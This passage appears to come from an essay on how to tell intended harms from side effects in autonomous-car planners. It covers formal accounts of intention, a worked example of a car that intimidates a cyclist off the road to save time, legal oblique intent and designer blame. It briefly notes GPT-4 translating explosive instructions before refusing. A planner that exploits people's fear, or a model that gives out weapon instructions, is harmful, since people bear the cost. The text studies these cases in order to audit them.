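A receding-horizon planner fills the third role best, because it replans from every new measurement and adjusts its actions toward whatever keeps the cost low. It fills the first role only partly, because a solver looks for low-cost actions without setting intermediate goals, unless it belongs to a stack of planners like LeCun's. It fills the second role least well, because the actions within one plan fit together but the next plan can drop all of them. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* describes people as planning creatures whose plans guide their later conduct, and a planner that starts afresh every tenth of a second hardly fits this description. For such a planner, "intended" can reasonably mean only that the harm helps to explain why the planner chose its present action.

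### Formal definitions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a formal logic so that a program can check actions against it. An action passes if no rule forbids it, its net benefit up to a time horizon $H$ exceeds a threshold, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. They found a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, too hard to formalize. They suggest adding the check on top of existing planners.

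Such a layer could be only of limited use to a receding-horizon controller. It doesn't count harms that occur after the horizon $H$, and the program requires a statement of what the agent intends, which most planners don't contain.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test whether one effect is a means to another by deleting every statement about the objects involved in the first and checking whether the second still occurs. If the window doesn't break without the stone, throwing the stone was a means of breaking it. They call this definition far from perfect, and it is hard to interpret when both effects involve the same objects.

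*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) derives intentions from choices instead. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the idea with the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get it. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect.

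In terms of cost, suppose the planner chose plan $a$, which causes a harm $h$, over a more expensive plan $b$. Let $J(b \mid h)$ be what $b$ would cost if the same harm were guaranteed to happen under $b$ too. The harm counts as intended if, for some such $b$,

$$J(b \mid h) \le J(a).$$

When an agent acts for several reasons at once, the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that together pass this test. Ward and colleagues consider only a single decision, though that decision may be the choice of a whole policy.

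### Rerunning the planner without the harm

An auditor who can edit the prediction model can run a simpler test by replacing the part that produces the harm with one in which the harm never happens. Everything that depends on the harm changes accordingly, while the cost function, constraints, horizon, starting state and solver settings stay the same. If the planner now chooses a different first action, the original choice depended on the harm.

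Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist in a narrow lane. Following the cyclist carries a penalty of 10 for delay over the plan. The car could instead close up to within a metre, and its model predicts that the cyclist would then swerve onto the verge and leave the lane clear. That plan carries a penalty of 2 for delay and a programmed penalty of 3 for forcing a cyclist off the road. On another road, the same car is behind a tractor, and following again carries a penalty of 10. Overtaking would take the car close to an oncoming cyclist, who the model predicts would swerve onto the verge. That plan carries the same two penalties, 2 for delay and 3 for forcing a cyclist off the road.

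| Situation | Cost of following | Cost of the other plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the cyclist, as modelled | 10 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Close up |
| Behind the cyclist, no swerve | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | Follow |
| Behind the tractor, as modelled | 10 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Overtake |
| Behind the tractor, no swerve | 10 | 2 | Overtake |

If the cyclist in the lane doesn't swerve, closing up saves no time and adds 1 to the total cost for hard braking, so the car follows instead. This shows that the car was using the swerve as a means of saving time. Behind the tractor, the car overtakes whether or not there is a swerve, so the swerve is a side effect. The total costs and the charges are the same on both roads, so an auditor who looked only at those would miss the difference.

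The charge of 3 doesn't show that the planner avoids using the harm, because the planner can incur the charge and still gain. A charge above 8 would stop both manoeuvres. To stop only the intimidation, a designer could keep the charge at 3 but calculate the delay as if the cyclist had stayed in the lane. Closing up would then total 14, while overtaking the tractor would still total 5.

The definition by Ward and colleagues gives the same answers here. With a guaranteed swerve, following the cyclist costs 5, which is as good as closing up. Following the tractor costs 13, because the oncoming cyclist's swerve doesn't help the car. But the two tests can disagree. Suppose the slow cyclist leaves enough room to pass, but the model predicts the rush of air will push them onto the verge. The car would pass even without the swerve, so it doesn't need it. But a guaranteed swerve would clear the lane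 even if the car followed the cyclist instead of passing, so the definition counts the swerve as intended.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test would delete the cyclist altogether, which leads to the opposite error. With no cyclist in the narrow lane, the car gets through easily, so the test doesn't classify the swerve as a means.

### Ways to get a wrong answer

A harm may lower a plan's cost even when the car would choose the same plan without it. Suppose the program also added a cost of 2 for leaving a long gap ahead, which the car does only when it follows at a distance. Following the cyclist would then cost 12, while closing up would still cost 5 with the swerve and 11 without it. The car would close up either way, but removing the swerve would raise the plan's cost from 5 to 11, so the auditor should record the change in cost as well. This comparison resembles Antony Duff's "test of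 failure", a legal test of whether the agent would count the action as a failure if the result didn't come about. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies the test to machines. Behind the tractor, removing the swerve lowers the cost from 5 to 2, so the harm contributed nothing to the plan's success.

An auditor who removes harms one at a time can also miss intended ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would still plant it to kill just one of them, whichever it was. Removing either death alone leaves his choice unchanged, which wrongly suggests that he intended neither. The auditor therefore has to remove harms in combination too.

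Bennett's problem also arises from the choice of variables. In one trolley case, the tram will stop only if it hits a man on a side track. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whoever diverts the tram intends the man's death if the model uses a single variable for the hit and the death, but intends the hit and not the death if the model uses separate variables. Likewise, if the car's model had one variable for the swerve and another for the cyclist's injury, removing only the injury would change nothing, and the injury would count as a side effect. Quinn's question suggests that the auditor should instead remove the earliest event in which the plan makes use of the person, which here is the swerve.

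An auditor who can't edit the model can change its environment and watch what it does. Ward and colleagues discuss a video-game agent that had always found a coin at the far end of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not been aiming for the coin. Such tests are harder to interpret with language models. GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues point out that the extra sentence may instead have changed what GPT-4 recognized in the text, or how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

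### Foreseen harms in law

A side effect can still be a crime. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a man who blows up his own aircraft in flight for the insurance. Under counterfactual definitions of intent, he didn't directly intend to kill the people on board, since he would have planted the bomb even if they were going to survive. English law covers such cases with oblique intent, which allows a jury to find that he intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and he knew it. The US Model Penal Code has a similar category for people who act "knowingly".

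Under Ashton's formal version, a harm is obliquely intended if its predicted probability exceeds a threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its aim. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the deaths are certain if the owner gets the insurance money he wants. An auditor can apply this definition knowing only the planner's predictions and aim, without its whole cost function. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) predicts that courts will find oblique intent easier to establish in an algorithm than direct intent. Behind the tractor, the model predicted the swerve with certainty, so the swerve meets the definition of oblique intent.

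After a crash, investigators may want to judge a whole series of actions. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the probability of a collision under the car's policy, $P_\pi$, with the highest and lowest that any reasonable policy could produce:

$$\rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

A high $\rho$ counts as evidence of intention only if the car had enough influence, which they measure by $P_{\max} - P_{\min}$. In their simulation, a car on a slippery road hits a pedestrian who had been hidden behind a parked truck. The car's $\rho$ was 0.73, but its influence averaged only 0.18, too little for a conclusion. They then varied the ice, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, $\rho$ averaged 0.84 and influence averaged 0.50, enough by their thresholds to count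 as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. Another driving program had a $\rho$ of 0.14, which is evidence against intention.

This measure can't distinguish a means from a side effect, so recklessness can produce a high score just as malice can. In the cyclist example, $\rho$ is 1 on both roads because the car chose the plan most likely to cause a swerve each time.

In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) use a car's actual code to answer more specific questions about what it would do in other circumstances. In their example, the car enters a junction without the right of way because another car is signalling a turn, but the other car goes straight on and they collide. A reasonable car might have waited if the signal had been different, while an impatient one would have gone anyway. A car that tries to cause collisions would wait even when it arrived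 first, to lure the other car into its path. An automated prover answers such questions for every situation that fits the description. Judson and colleagues hold whoever is answerable for the car responsible, because they don't regard the program as a moral agent.

### Four kinds of harm

Harmful outcomes of a receding-horizon system fall into four cases, which differ in what the plans predicted and in what people could have known.

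| Harm | What the plans predicted | Planner rerun without the harm | What the designers could foresee | What the operator could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used as a means | The harm and a benefit from it | Action changes or its cost rises | The tactic, from simulations with the harm removed | Little before the first complaints |
| Accepted at a price | The harm or its probability | Same action, at a lower cost | The kind of harm and roughly how often it occurs | The same, if the designers disclose the price |
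| Beyond the horizon or absent from the model | Nothing | No change | What the horizon and the model leave out | A pattern, once people report it |
| Produced only by switching between plans | A safe outcome every time | No change | The failure rate, from closed-loop simulations | Wavering, on the road or in the log |

Under the doctrine of double effect, closing up on the cyclist is wrong even if it saves a lot of time. Quinn would require a larger benefit to justify this harm than to justify an equal harm that was a side effect, and a consequentialist would judge both swerves alike. None of these views implies that the designers intended what the planner used. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) assesses intent at the level of design and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. Designers who modelled the cyclist's fear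 so that the car could exploit it intended the swerve. If the model learned the reaction from traffic data and nobody checked what the planner did with it, the designers were careless. Anyone who learns of the tactic and leaves the program unchanged knowingly accepts it.

When designers set the penalty for a harm, they decide in advance what counts as a proportionate reason for the planner to cause it. Here they set a penalty of 3 for forcing a cyclist onto the verge, so they judged that avoiding a delay penalty of 8 justifies it. Under double effect, others can dispute that penalty and also ask whether the car could have waited for a gap. A consequentialist would ask only whether the penalty is right.

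The law's test of virtual certainty is harder to apply to a fleet. If each overtaking manoeuvre has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone, no single manoeuvre makes an injury virtually certain. But a fleet that overtakes ten million times a year will injure ten people on average, and the chance that it injures nobody is about 1 in 22,000. Whether the company obliquely intends an injury then depends on whether the law treats its act as one manoeuvre or as the release of the fleet. Almost any large carmaker would meet the test if the act were the release of its fleet, so meeting it that way can't be enough on its own for a serious crime.

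If the harm lay beyond the horizon or outside the model, the planner neither intended nor foresaw it, and double effect has nothing to say about the plan. Responsibility then depends on what people should have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an act with its alternatives using the probabilities the agent ought to have had, as for a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. Suppose another driver has a 5% chance per year of running into the back of the car that brakes late for red lights, and a longer horizon would reduce this to 1%. The designers' degree of blameworthiness for such a collision is at most 0.04. If the longer horizon costs more, the figure becomes

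$$0.04\,\Bigl(1-\frac{c}{N}\Bigr),$$

where $c$ is the extra cost and $N$ determines how far cost excuses people. With $c$ at a quarter of $N$, the result is 0.03. The definition leaves the choice of $N$ to whoever is judging.

Designers could also exploit this case by leaving cyclists' reactions out of the model. The swerve behind the tractor would then disappear from the plans, and rerunning the planner would reveal nothing. An auditor who finds a gap in the model should ask who knew about it and why it is there.

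The car that hit the crate belongs to the last case. All seven plans predicted a clear pass, so there was no harm to remove from any of them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues mention "responsibility voids", in which a group should answer for an outcome that none of its members intended. The designers can still answer for the crash, even though a series of plans may look like such a void. They can't excuse it as a necessary trade-off, because keeping the car on its first side would have had almost no drawbacks. Applying double effect only to the separate plans would miss this fault. An operator who notices such wavering and sends the car out again the next day shares the responsibility for what happens then.
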